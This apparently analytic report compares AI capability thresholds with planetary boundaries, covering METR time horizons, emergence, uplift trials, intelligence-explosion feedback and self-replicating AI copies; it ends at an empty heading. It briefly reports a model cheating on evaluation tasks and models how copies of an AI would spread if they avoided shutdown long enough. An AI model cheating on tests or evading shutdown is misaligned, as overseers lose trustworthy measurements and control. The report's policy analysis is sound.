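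Smooth growth can look like jumps to a company that tests only finished models. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, a model released six months after its predecessor has a horizon 2.6 times as long.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single measurement. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

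Measurement is hardest for the most capable models. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of growth if horizons double every four months. A scoring decision alone could therefore put a large jump into the published series.

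*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with new tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

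AI also performs worse on real work inside companies than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at 80 percent success. The horizons it extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Both could be rising smoothly, but a limit set on one would be a poor guide to the other.

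### When the unit creates the jump

Some jumps in the time horizon come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of that time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. A small gain in ability can therefore carry a system across this range and multiply its horizon by up to fifteen. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

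This matters mostly for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend. When they plotted estimated ability directly, the rescaled series almost matched METR's published one.

The time horizon may also fail as a measure at the top of the scale. METR (2026) acknowledges a good argument that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, so growth would eventually have to become faster than any exponential. There is little data on how that would happen. If it did, the horizon would rise to infinity even if the underlying ability rose only modestly.

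A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, does not use human time. The research group Epoch AI calculates it by combining many benchmarks into one score. It finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training have gained 6 points a year. The 90 percent interval for the score of one leading model, o3, is about 3 points wide, or almost three months of progress at the faster rate.

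A change of slope can mislead forecasters as badly as a jump. A forecast that extended the line of 6 points a year from September 2024 would have been 16 points too low two years later. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived. This agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it seems, because both measures rely on tasks with checkable answers, which suit reasoning models well.

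Researchers disagree about whether progress has sped up again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, draws on data about models that Anthropic had not released. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

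The data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same slope before and after. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026) replotted the points in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

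### Ability against computing power

A language model learns in training to predict the next fragment of text, and its prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. Performance on particular tasks seemed to jump instead. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that reasoning, arithmetic and translation improved abruptly in the GPT series once models had more than tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

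In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) credits them with documenting more than 100 such abilities. One was few-shot arithmetic, in which a model sees a few worked sums and has to solve another. It appeared at about 2.3 × 10^22 training operations, less than 1/400 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

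Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit number right with probability q, then raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the chance of getting all five right from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. On a plot of exact answers, the larger model seems to have acquired arithmetic, while a plot of correct digits shows a steady gain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces their result that jumps in accuracy become smooth, predictable curves under measures that give partial credit.

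This was a strong reply to the claim that large models acquire abilities out of nowhere, but it is a weaker reply to concerns about harm, where the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one. An attack program with one wrong instruction may do nothing. If so, partial credit tracks progress toward a dangerous ability, while exact match shows when the ability becomes usable.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled whether AI capabilities rise smoothly or in jumps, partly because researchers use "emergent" in several ways. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some studies apply it to any ability that developers did not explicitly train, such as analogical reasoning, whether or not it appeared suddenly. It also describes a rival explanation for the jumps, that larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in a prompt and at following instructions.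 *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) uses a narrower meaning that excludes abilities that develop smoothly.

The review of developmental interpretability separates sharp transitions, such as few-shot arithmetic, from gradual ones, such as the steady fall in prediction error. It also cites analyses that find hidden improvement before an ability seems to appear, which supports the view of Schaeffer's group. By contrast, the 2025 paper on small models reports phase transitions at sizes far below those at which Wei's group saw jumps. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still called the suddenness of new abilities contested.

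People who think AI abilities rise smoothly and people who think they jump can both be right about the same model. Accuracy on some tasks jumps as models grow, but a finer measure usually shows improvement before the jump. The two sides disagree mainly about which measure should count as ability.

### Success at a task against ability

The same effect is much stronger in tasks with many steps. If a task has 20 steps and an AI system completes each one with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p^20. The table shows how the chance of success depends on the number of steps.

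| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 1% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

When reliability per step rises from 0.80 to 0.98, an increase of less than a quarter, success on the 20-step task rises almost sixtyfold. A tester who measured only success on the whole task would see the system go from hardly ever completing it to usually completing it.

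Scores on some hard benchmarks have risen quickly. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Leading models also gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

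If every Tier 4 problem had 20 independent steps, reliability per step would have had to rise from 0.861 to 0.9988. The error rate per step would then have fallen from 14 percent to about 0.1 percent, halving roughly every two months. The rise in scores therefore requires very fast progress, but not a sudden leap in ability. We can't tell from the two scores alone whether that progress came steadily or in a few large jumps.

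The 20-step model is also too simple because an AI system that notices a mistake can try again. If it catches half its failed steps and retries each one once, its reliability per step rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 1 to 8 percent. Success at long tasks therefore comes earlier than the table suggests.

A more serious problem is that failures are not independent. METR runs each system six times on each task. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83 percent of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task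 had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the attempts were independent.

Their statistical model treats success as a contest between the system's ability α and the task's difficulty θ. Leaving out some corrections, the probability P of success follows

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − βθ,

where β sets how much difficulty counts. A rise in α from 2 below βθ to 2 above it takes P from 12 to 88 percent. The model fits METR's data better than METR's own does, but both assume a smooth curve, so neither can serve as evidence that success rises smoothly.

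A system tends to be either able or unable to do a particular task, so its success rate on that task could jump over a short range of ability. The average over many tasks still rises gradually if their difficulties are spread out, just as regional collapses at different pressures add up to a gradual global decline. Scores will rise steeply on a benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard, and so will the risk in a threat model that depends on one scarce step, such as finding an unknown software flaw. A smooth average across 228 tasks doesn't show that ability at that step will also rise smoothly.

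### Harm against ability

Nobody can directly measure how much harm a model of a given ability would cause. The closest evidence comes from uplift trials, in which researchers give some people an AI system and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do at harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones.

The largest of the studies described here, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), gave 153 people with little laboratory experience four hours of training in using AI. It then randomly assigned them to use either the internet only or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five practical tasks.

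Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the workflow, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect.

Only nine people finished, so the data are compatible with anything from a large fall in completion to almost a threefold rise. A trial of this size had a good chance of detecting a difference only if AI more than tripled the share who finished. Small gains can also multiply along a chain of tasks. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be 2.7 times as likely, and the trial could easily have missed an increase of that size.

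AI helped much more on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight benchmarks. Ten people without a scientific background answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.6 to 6.9).

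The contrast suggests that lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle in the laboratory, where the tasks required manual skill, unfamiliar equipment and procedures lasting several days. Under a threshold based on written tests, the uplift would have looked large, but the practical trial found little or none. The gap between written and practical results may shrink as models get better at guiding practical work.

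Each trial compares people without AI to people using the AI of one period. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and neither trial covers the latest ones. Showing how harm changes as AI ability rises would require running the same trial with several generations of models. With groups the size of the laboratory trial's, testing four generations and a control group would take about 380 people, and could still miss differences smaller than threefold between neighbouring generations.

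Even a complete uplift curve would not show how harm rises. In the formula from the previous section, the expected number of successful attacks is proportional to uplift if the number of attackers stays the same. But easier attacks may also attract more attackers. If doubling the uplift also doubled the number of groups that try, there would be four times as many successes. Better defences would reduce that number. Harm could stay almost flat until AI solves the hardest step in an attack and then rise steeply, but these trials can't show where the steep rise would begin.

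### Steep response or tipping point?

The available data are not enough to identify a tipping point in AI ability or harm. As with ecosystems, a jump alone would not establish one. The test is whether ability falls back when the control variable returns to its earlier level.

For computing power, developers can do something close to this by training a smaller model. They normally train each size from scratch, so the smaller model's ability doesn't depend on whether a larger one already exists. If few-shot arithmetic appears at 13 billion parameters but not at 7 billion, that holds whichever model was trained first. The jumps that Wei's group plotted are therefore steep responses at most. Phase transitions during the training of a single model are different, because a model could in principle depend on the path its training took.

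AI capabilities would stay high even if computing budgets shrank, because researchers don't forget a training method once it works. This would be true whether or not past progress had been smooth. Harm could also be hard to reverse, because a developer can withdraw a model from its own service but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Neither case requires a reinforcing feedback like the one in the lake model.

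AI that speeds up AI research could supply such a feedback, because more capable AI would then help to make AI more capable. The doubling of Anthropic's pace is compatible with that, but a better training method or more computing power can also produce a steeper slope, or a jump followed by a steeper slope. Uplift trials provide even less evidence about feedback, because a single comparison fits a straight line, a steep curve and a fold equally well.

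## Are capability thresholds the same kind of limit as planetary boundaries?

Capability thresholds and planetary boundaries are both chosen limits, but they rest on different evidence. Planetary boundaries apply to a single planet with a long record of past conditions, while capability thresholds are meant to prevent disasters that have not happened. How likely those disasters are depends on defences as well as on AI.

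Capability thresholds for misuse mostly mark a point on a continuously rising risk. Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, or that copies itself, may instead come before a feedback threshold, the point at which a process starts to amplify itself.

### Five points of comparison

| | Planetary boundary | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Control variable | Usually a physical quantity, added up over everyone's contributions | The ability of one model, which testers infer from its scores |
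| Reference state | The Holocene | A world without the model, or with the models people already have |
| Response | Partly visible in the geological past, for some processes | A few uplift trials, otherwise scenarios |
| Safety margin | The distance from the boundary to the far end of the zone of uncertainty | Cautious testing and early action, rarely a number |
| Who chooses | Scientists, who cannot enforce it | Mostly the developer, who has to act on it |

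The climate boundary limits a total to which every country contributes, so no country can keep the world within it on its own. Most capability thresholds apply to one model at a time. If ten developers each released a model that added a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of catastrophe, each could comply with a limit set at that level, but together they would add a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000.

The planetary boundaries framework uses the Holocene both as the baseline for measuring change and as the condition to preserve. The baseline for a capability threshold serves only for measurement. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, but nobody proposes going back to them. Once people have a model, nobody can directly observe the world without it. Uplift trials reconstruct a small part of that world by giving a control group only the internet.

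Researchers cannot rerun Earth's history under different conditions, but they can study past periods when CO2 was higher. AI developers can test one model thousands of times and compare groups of people who use it, but they have no past AI catastrophe to learn from. The difference is smaller for planetary boundaries with weaker evidence. The first nitrogen boundary, for example, was also a guess, as the paper that proposed it acknowledged.

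The margins differ most in how long they last. CO2 rose from 387 ppm in 2009 to 423 ppm in 2025, about 2.25 ppm a year. At that pace, crossing the 100 ppm between the climate boundary and the high-risk line takes about 44 years. METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, so a sixfold margin on that scale would last about 11 months.

A margin also helps only if people notice when a model has entered it. METR's reviewers, who had access to a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, agree that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But they consider it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

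Seven planetary boundaries have been crossed without obliging anyone to act, whereas a capability threshold is a rule for action. The developer who writes the threshold also bears the burden of obeying it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three ways to classify AI systems. Developers can do it quickly but without independent checks, regulators have more authority but are slow and imprecise, and an independent body, the option they prefer, could certify the results. Using an independent body would make capability thresholds more like planetary boundaries, which were set by scientists with no product to release.

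### Misuse thresholds

Thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber misuse are chosen limits on a continuous pressure. In the formula for the extra yearly risk, n × p × (u − 1) × s, raising the uplift u from 10.9 to 11.1 adds about 2 percent to the risk, and lowering it again removes the increase. The risk can still rise steeply with uplift where an attack depends on one scarce skill.

A feedback threshold is plausible if successful attacks cause further attacks. Suppose each success inspires or funds 20 new attempts, of which 3 percent succeed. Each success then leads to 0.6 more on average, so a wave of attacks dies out. If AI doubles the success rate to 6 percent, each success leads to 1.2 more, and the wave grows.

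Harm could become self-sustaining if each successful attempt led to enough new attempts to produce another success. This could happen with common crimes such as fraud, where the proceeds fund the next attempt, but it is unlikely for catastrophic attacks. If an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and AI raises that chance elevenfold, each success would have to lead to about 9,000 new attempts. It is therefore reasonable to treat the threshold as a chosen limit for the harms that companies' frameworks cover.

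Defences can change where a capability threshold should be set. In the earlier example of a four-step attack, AI help raised the chance of success to 36 percent. If defenders cut the success rate of one of the easier steps from 90 to 30 percent, the overall chance falls to 12 percent, although the model is as capable as before. By contrast, a sea wall reduces the damage from a collapsing ice sheet but does not change the temperature at which the ice sheet collapses.

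Defences can also fail after a developer has relied on them. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model that anyone can download, for under $200 of computing. If safeguards had been stopping nine in ten attempts at misuse, removing them would multiply the risk by ten with no change in the model's abilities.

### AI that speeds up AI research

According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it further. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which works against this feedback loop.

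Let S stand for the level of AI software, defined so that doubling S lets the same computers do twice as much research. If AI does all the research, software grows at the rate

d(ln S)/dt = c × S^(a − b),

where c is a constant, a measures how strongly extra research speeds up progress, and b measures how much harder improvements become to find. When a equals b, software doubles at regular intervals. When a is greater than b, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and when a is smaller, each takes longer.

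Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, state the same condition with a single number, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the equation above, r is a/b, so the critical value is 1. They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean accelerating progress from software alone, with a fixed stock of computers.

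In their example, the first doubling takes a month. At r = 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The doubling times add up to 81 days, at which point the equation gives infinite software. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as real systems approach physical limits, so progress would slow before then, but they don't know how far away those limits are. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. Software would still double about five times in the first year, which they think may be similar to today's yearly progress from software and hardware combined.

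In this model, r = 1 is a real dynamical threshold. The growth rate g follows dg/dt = (a − b)g², so it falls toward zero when r is below 1 and rises without limit when r is above 1. But the change there is less abrupt than the lake's collapse, because progress looks similar on both sides for a while. If the first doubling takes a month, the first five doublings take 167 days at r = 0.93 and 137 days at r = 1.07.

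The loop is weaker while people still do part of the research. If AI work adds to human work and supplies a share q of the total, progress accelerates by itself only when q × r is greater than 1. AI then has to supply more than half of the research at r = 2, and more than 83 percent at r = 1.2. At r = 1 or below, no share is enough.

This calculation helps compare Anthropic's threshold, at which AI compresses two years of progress into one, with the feedback threshold. If progress is proportional to research effort and human effort stays constant, the pace doubles when q reaches one half. The two thresholds then coincide if r is 2. If r is higher, Anthropic's threshold comes too late, after the feedback threshold. If r is lower, Anthropic's threshold comes first or there is no feedback threshold. Anthropic chose a doubling because it is a large and recognisable change, so its threshold is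 a chosen limit that may or may not have a feedback threshold beyond it.

Waiting for full automation would be riskier. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI had fully automated research. At r = 2, for example, progress would start to accelerate by itself while people were still doing almost half the work.

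### Is r above 1?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew when people did nearly all the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first number by the logarithm of the second gives r = 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, including those in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

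The last column of the table gives results from the model above, without accounting for researchers who duplicate each other's work. A value below 1 means progress accelerates.

| Estimate | Evidence | r (range) | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 1.15 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 0.96 |
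| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 0.89 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 0.87 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 0.72 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | 1–4 | 1.00–0.59 |
| Eth and Davidson, with fixed computing power | Several fields, adjusted by judgment | 0.5–2 | 2.00–0.71 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges extend below it. Ho and Whitfill find the evidence suggestive but very uncertain. They argue that the debate relies on weak data and badly specified models, and call for experiments.

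Eth and Davidson lower their range for fixed computing power because computing power grew throughout the periods the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger experiments. If hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene, they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) analyse this objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If AI researchers can easily make up for a lack of computing power, progress accelerates under the same condition as before, a greater than b. If they can't, a growing number of them will wait for experiments to finish, and progress will accelerate only if b is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Progress would then speed up even with a fixed number of human researchers. This condition is much stricter,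 and it contradicts the usual finding that ideas get harder to find. According to Tadepalli, estimates of how well AI researchers and computing power can replace each other range from not at all to easily.

Tadepalli adds a second requirement. AI must also take over a growing share of research tasks, not just become more efficient. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. If only the share grows, the same computers have to cover more tasks with no added AI labour. Each requirement has its own ratio that must exceed 1. The estimated ratio is 1.07 for efficiency, as in the table, and 3.45 for the share of tasks, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

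Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it does not address Whitfill and Wu's objection. In the model, the rate of efficiency progress is the most useful input to measure, because knowing its true value would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

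In Tadepalli's model, a policy that held the efficiency ratio at or below 1 would rule out an explosion, so it would be a chosen limit set just short of a feedback threshold. The central estimate of the ratio would need to fall by only about 6 percent to meet it. But the estimate ranges from 0.45 to 2.52, so a regulator can't tell whether the limit would require no change or a cut of more than half.

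Training time could also slow the loop. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many such loops advance in separate steps that may take months or years. If every generation needed two months of training, there could be at most six generations a year. But Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient methods could shorten each training run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

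The evidence supports treating the threshold for AI research differently from misuse thresholds, because AI research ability could plausibly amplify itself and estimates of how strongly it would do so are close to the critical value. But the evidence does not show that a feedback threshold lies at any particular level of ability.

### How much of the research AI does now

Companies' own figures give more information about q, the share of research that AI supplies, than about r. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year.

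If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI supplies about 40 percent of current progress. If q is 40 percent, progress would already be accelerating by itself only if r were above 2.5. When METR includes models from other companies, the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4-fold, which would reduce AI's share to about 23 percent and require r to exceed 4.4. These shares are rough and probably underestimate q, because part of the progress comes from computing power rather than research. They suggest that Anthropic's loop is already substantial but probably not yet self-sustaining.

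The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports OpenAI's published figures, in which its agents complete 46 percent of the tasks researchers give them that would take a person two to four hours. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

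This unevenness limits how much research as a whole can speed up. If agents did 46 percent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.85 times as fast. At 79 percent it would go 4.8 times as fast, and at 25 percent only 1.3 times. The real share is probably lower than 46 percent, because that figure covers only work researchers chose to delegate, and they have reason to delegate what agents do well.

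OpenAI's figures on longer tasks and on experiments need similar caution. The Rundown AI notes that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention, and that the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. Researchers who ran experiments ran a record number in August, but they also had more computing power, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone.

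### AI systems that copy themselves

For an AI system that spreads by copying itself, the critical value is an average of one successor per copy. This average, R, is the number of copies each copy makes per day times the number of days it runs before someone shuts it down. If a copy makes a new one every ten days and lasts eight days, R is 0.8 and the system dies out. If it lasts twelve days, R is 1.2, and 100 copies become about 620 after ten generations.

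This is the strongest case for a real dynamical threshold among the three kinds, because the critical value of 1 follows from arithmetic, as it does for epidemics, rather than from a company's decision.

But no level of AI ability corresponds to R = 1 by itself, because defenders affect R as much as the system does. In the example, finding copies after eight days instead of twelve lowers R from above 1 to below 1. Eth and Davidson note that many countries kept COVID's reproduction number close to 1 for long periods by tightening restrictions when infections rose and relaxing them when infections fell. People could respond to spreading AI systems in the same way if they could detect them.

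Harm would also grow well before R reaches 1. An outbreak that starts with 100 copies produces 500 in total at R = 0.8 and 2,000 at R = 0.95, counting the originals, so a limit set exactly at 1 would be too lax. In this simple version, bringing R back below 1 ends the growth, so the threshold has no hysteresis.

Hysteresis could appear if defenders had limited capacity. Suppose each copy makes 0.1 new copies a day, and defenders can shut down at most 500 a day. An outbreak of 4,000 copies adds 400 a day, so defenders can shrink it. An outbreak of 6,000 adds 600 a day, so it keeps growing until something else stops it. The same AI system and defences then lead to different outcomes depending on the starting number, as in the lake with two stable states.

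A capability threshold for self-copying would therefore be a chosen limit on one of the factors that determine R. Toh and Jain say dangerous-capability tests should cover abilities including autonomous replication. Such tests can measure how well a system copies itself, but not how long its copies would survive.

### Silicon Boundaries

In March 2026, Thomä and Caldecott launched Silicon Boundaries, an explicit attempt to apply the idea of planetary boundaries to AI. The programme, a joint project of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs, also covers social media and other computer-based technologies, and much of it is advice for investors.

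The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's programme website, *Silicon Boundaries*, lists 45 boundaries in nine categories, including political stability, physical and mental health, and security. The March report counted just over thirty and gave no numerical limits, because the definitions and thresholds were still being prepared. One of its diagrams gives 1.5 °C of warming as the climate boundary. The same diagram marks the silicon boundary with three question marks and lists screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power as candidate control variables.

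The website describes a boundary both as the point where AI begins to erode something society needs and as the point where costs start to outweigh benefits. These points can be far apart. Suppose using an amount x of AI brings benefits of 10x and costs of x². Erosion begins as soon as x is above zero. Beyond x = 5, each further unit adds more cost than benefit, but total costs exceed total benefits only beyond x = 10. Someone could set a limit at any of these three points, but marginal cost rises at the same rate throughout, with no sudden change at any of them.

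The result also depends on how people weigh the costs. Someone who counts the costs double would find that they outweigh the benefits beyond x = 5 instead of 10. A Silicon Boundary, as defined, is therefore a chosen limit. Thomä and Caldecott write that the boundaries can exist even if the science is unsettled, but research alone could not find a boundary that depends on how people value costs and benefits.

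The website adds that crossing a boundary can trigger irreversible tipping points, which may be true but does not follow from the definition. In the example, a tipping point at x = 7 would come while AI still did more good than harm, so a limit at x = 10 would be too high to prevent it.

The March report's evidence mostly concerns the size of harms. Thomä and Caldecott cite a 26 percent higher risk of death from loneliness and a record post-war fall in an index of liberal democracy, but neither figure shows a reinforcing feedback. They come closer to describing such a feedback when they ask whether these technologies will erode the social conditions needed to use them safely. The process could amplify itself if weaker institutions regulated AI less well and poorly regulated AI weakened them further. They say their analysis of such dynamics is still under way.

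The website contrasts its movable thresholds with those for climate, which it calls relatively clear and physical. Its examples are 1.5 °C, 2 °C and the point at which ice sheets become unstable, and it adds that "The physics does not negotiate." Of these, only the ice-sheet threshold is physical. The other two are targets that governments negotiated. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they undertook to hold warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

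The 1.5 °C warming target is also a chosen limit rather than a physical threshold. Estimates of the warming at which the Greenland ice sheet becomes unstable run from 0.8 to 3.0 °C, so that could happen before warming reaches the target or long after. The planetary boundary for climate is a separate limit, set at 350 ppm of CO2.

The contrast between climate and AI holds for tipping points but not for limits. The website says that regulation, training and stronger institutions can move a Silicon Boundary outward. Climate limits can move for similar reasons, since Rockström and colleagues wrote that where a planetary boundary lies depends partly on how well societies could cope with the consequences. Adaptation cannot change the temperature at which an ice sheet becomes unstable, but it might shift a social tipping point, because the institutions and habits that people strengthen are part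 of the system that would tip.

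## Could any signal warn that a chosen limit is near?

A system's behaviour can sometimes warn that a tipping point is near. A chosen limit is a line that people have drawn, so a signal can appear on the way to it only if the system itself is changing there, for example because a tipping point lies a little further on. Otherwise, people have to measure how far the control variable is from the limit and how fast it is approaching.

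### Slowing down before a tipping point

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) described work from several fields suggesting that very different systems show similar warning signs before they tip. The best known is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. If the system is pictured as a ball in a valley, the valley flattens before it disappears, so the ball rolls back more slowly after a nudge.

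In the model dx/dt = r + x − x³, recovery from a small disturbance slows as r approaches the tipping point at 0.385. Near a stable state x*, the disturbance shrinks at the rate λ = 3x*² − 1, so a fraction exp(−λt) remains after time t. At r = 0, the lower stable state is −1 and λ is 2, so the disturbance halves in 0.35 time units. At r = 0.38, λ is 0.19 and halving takes 3.7 time units.

Researchers usually can't push an ocean current and time its recovery, but weather and other random disturbances push it all the time. When recovery is slow, each reading resembles the one before. In *Tipping points*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) add noise to the same equation. The correlation between two readings a time t apart is then exp(−λt), and the variance of the readings is σ²/(2λ), where σ is the strength of the noise. Both rise as λ falls toward zero.

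| r (or p) | Recovery rate, tipping model | Correlation between readings one time unit apart | Variance compared with r = 0 | Recovery rate, smooth system | Correlation, smooth system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 2.3 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 | 1 | 0.37 |

Much of the rise in correlation comes late. At r = 0.30, the system has covered 78 percent of the distance to the tipping point, but the correlation has risen only from 0.14 to 0.42. With 100 readings at each stage, each estimate would have a standard error of about 0.1, so an observer could only just tell the two values apart.

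The last two columns describe the smooth system dx/dt = p − x. Its recovery rate is 1 and its correlation is 0.37 at every value of p, so its fluctuations are the same just below a limit at p = 0.385 as just above it. They would also be the same if the limit were moved to 0.3. This is the basic argument that nothing in a system's dynamics warns that a chosen limit is near.

The ability of a finished AI model has no recovery rate to measure. The model's test score varies because its answers are partly random, but each run starts afresh from the same model, so nothing drifts back toward a resting state.

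Steep responses are a partial exception. In a system with one variable, the recovery rate is inversely proportional to the steepness of the response. At the steepest point of the lake model with moderate recycling, the lake takes eleven times as long to recover as it would without recycling, although no stable state disappears. If officials set a limit on the inflow near that point, they would see the lake recover more slowly as the inflow approached the limit. But the steep response would cause the slowing, so moving the limit would not change where the slowing occurred.

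### How the signals fail

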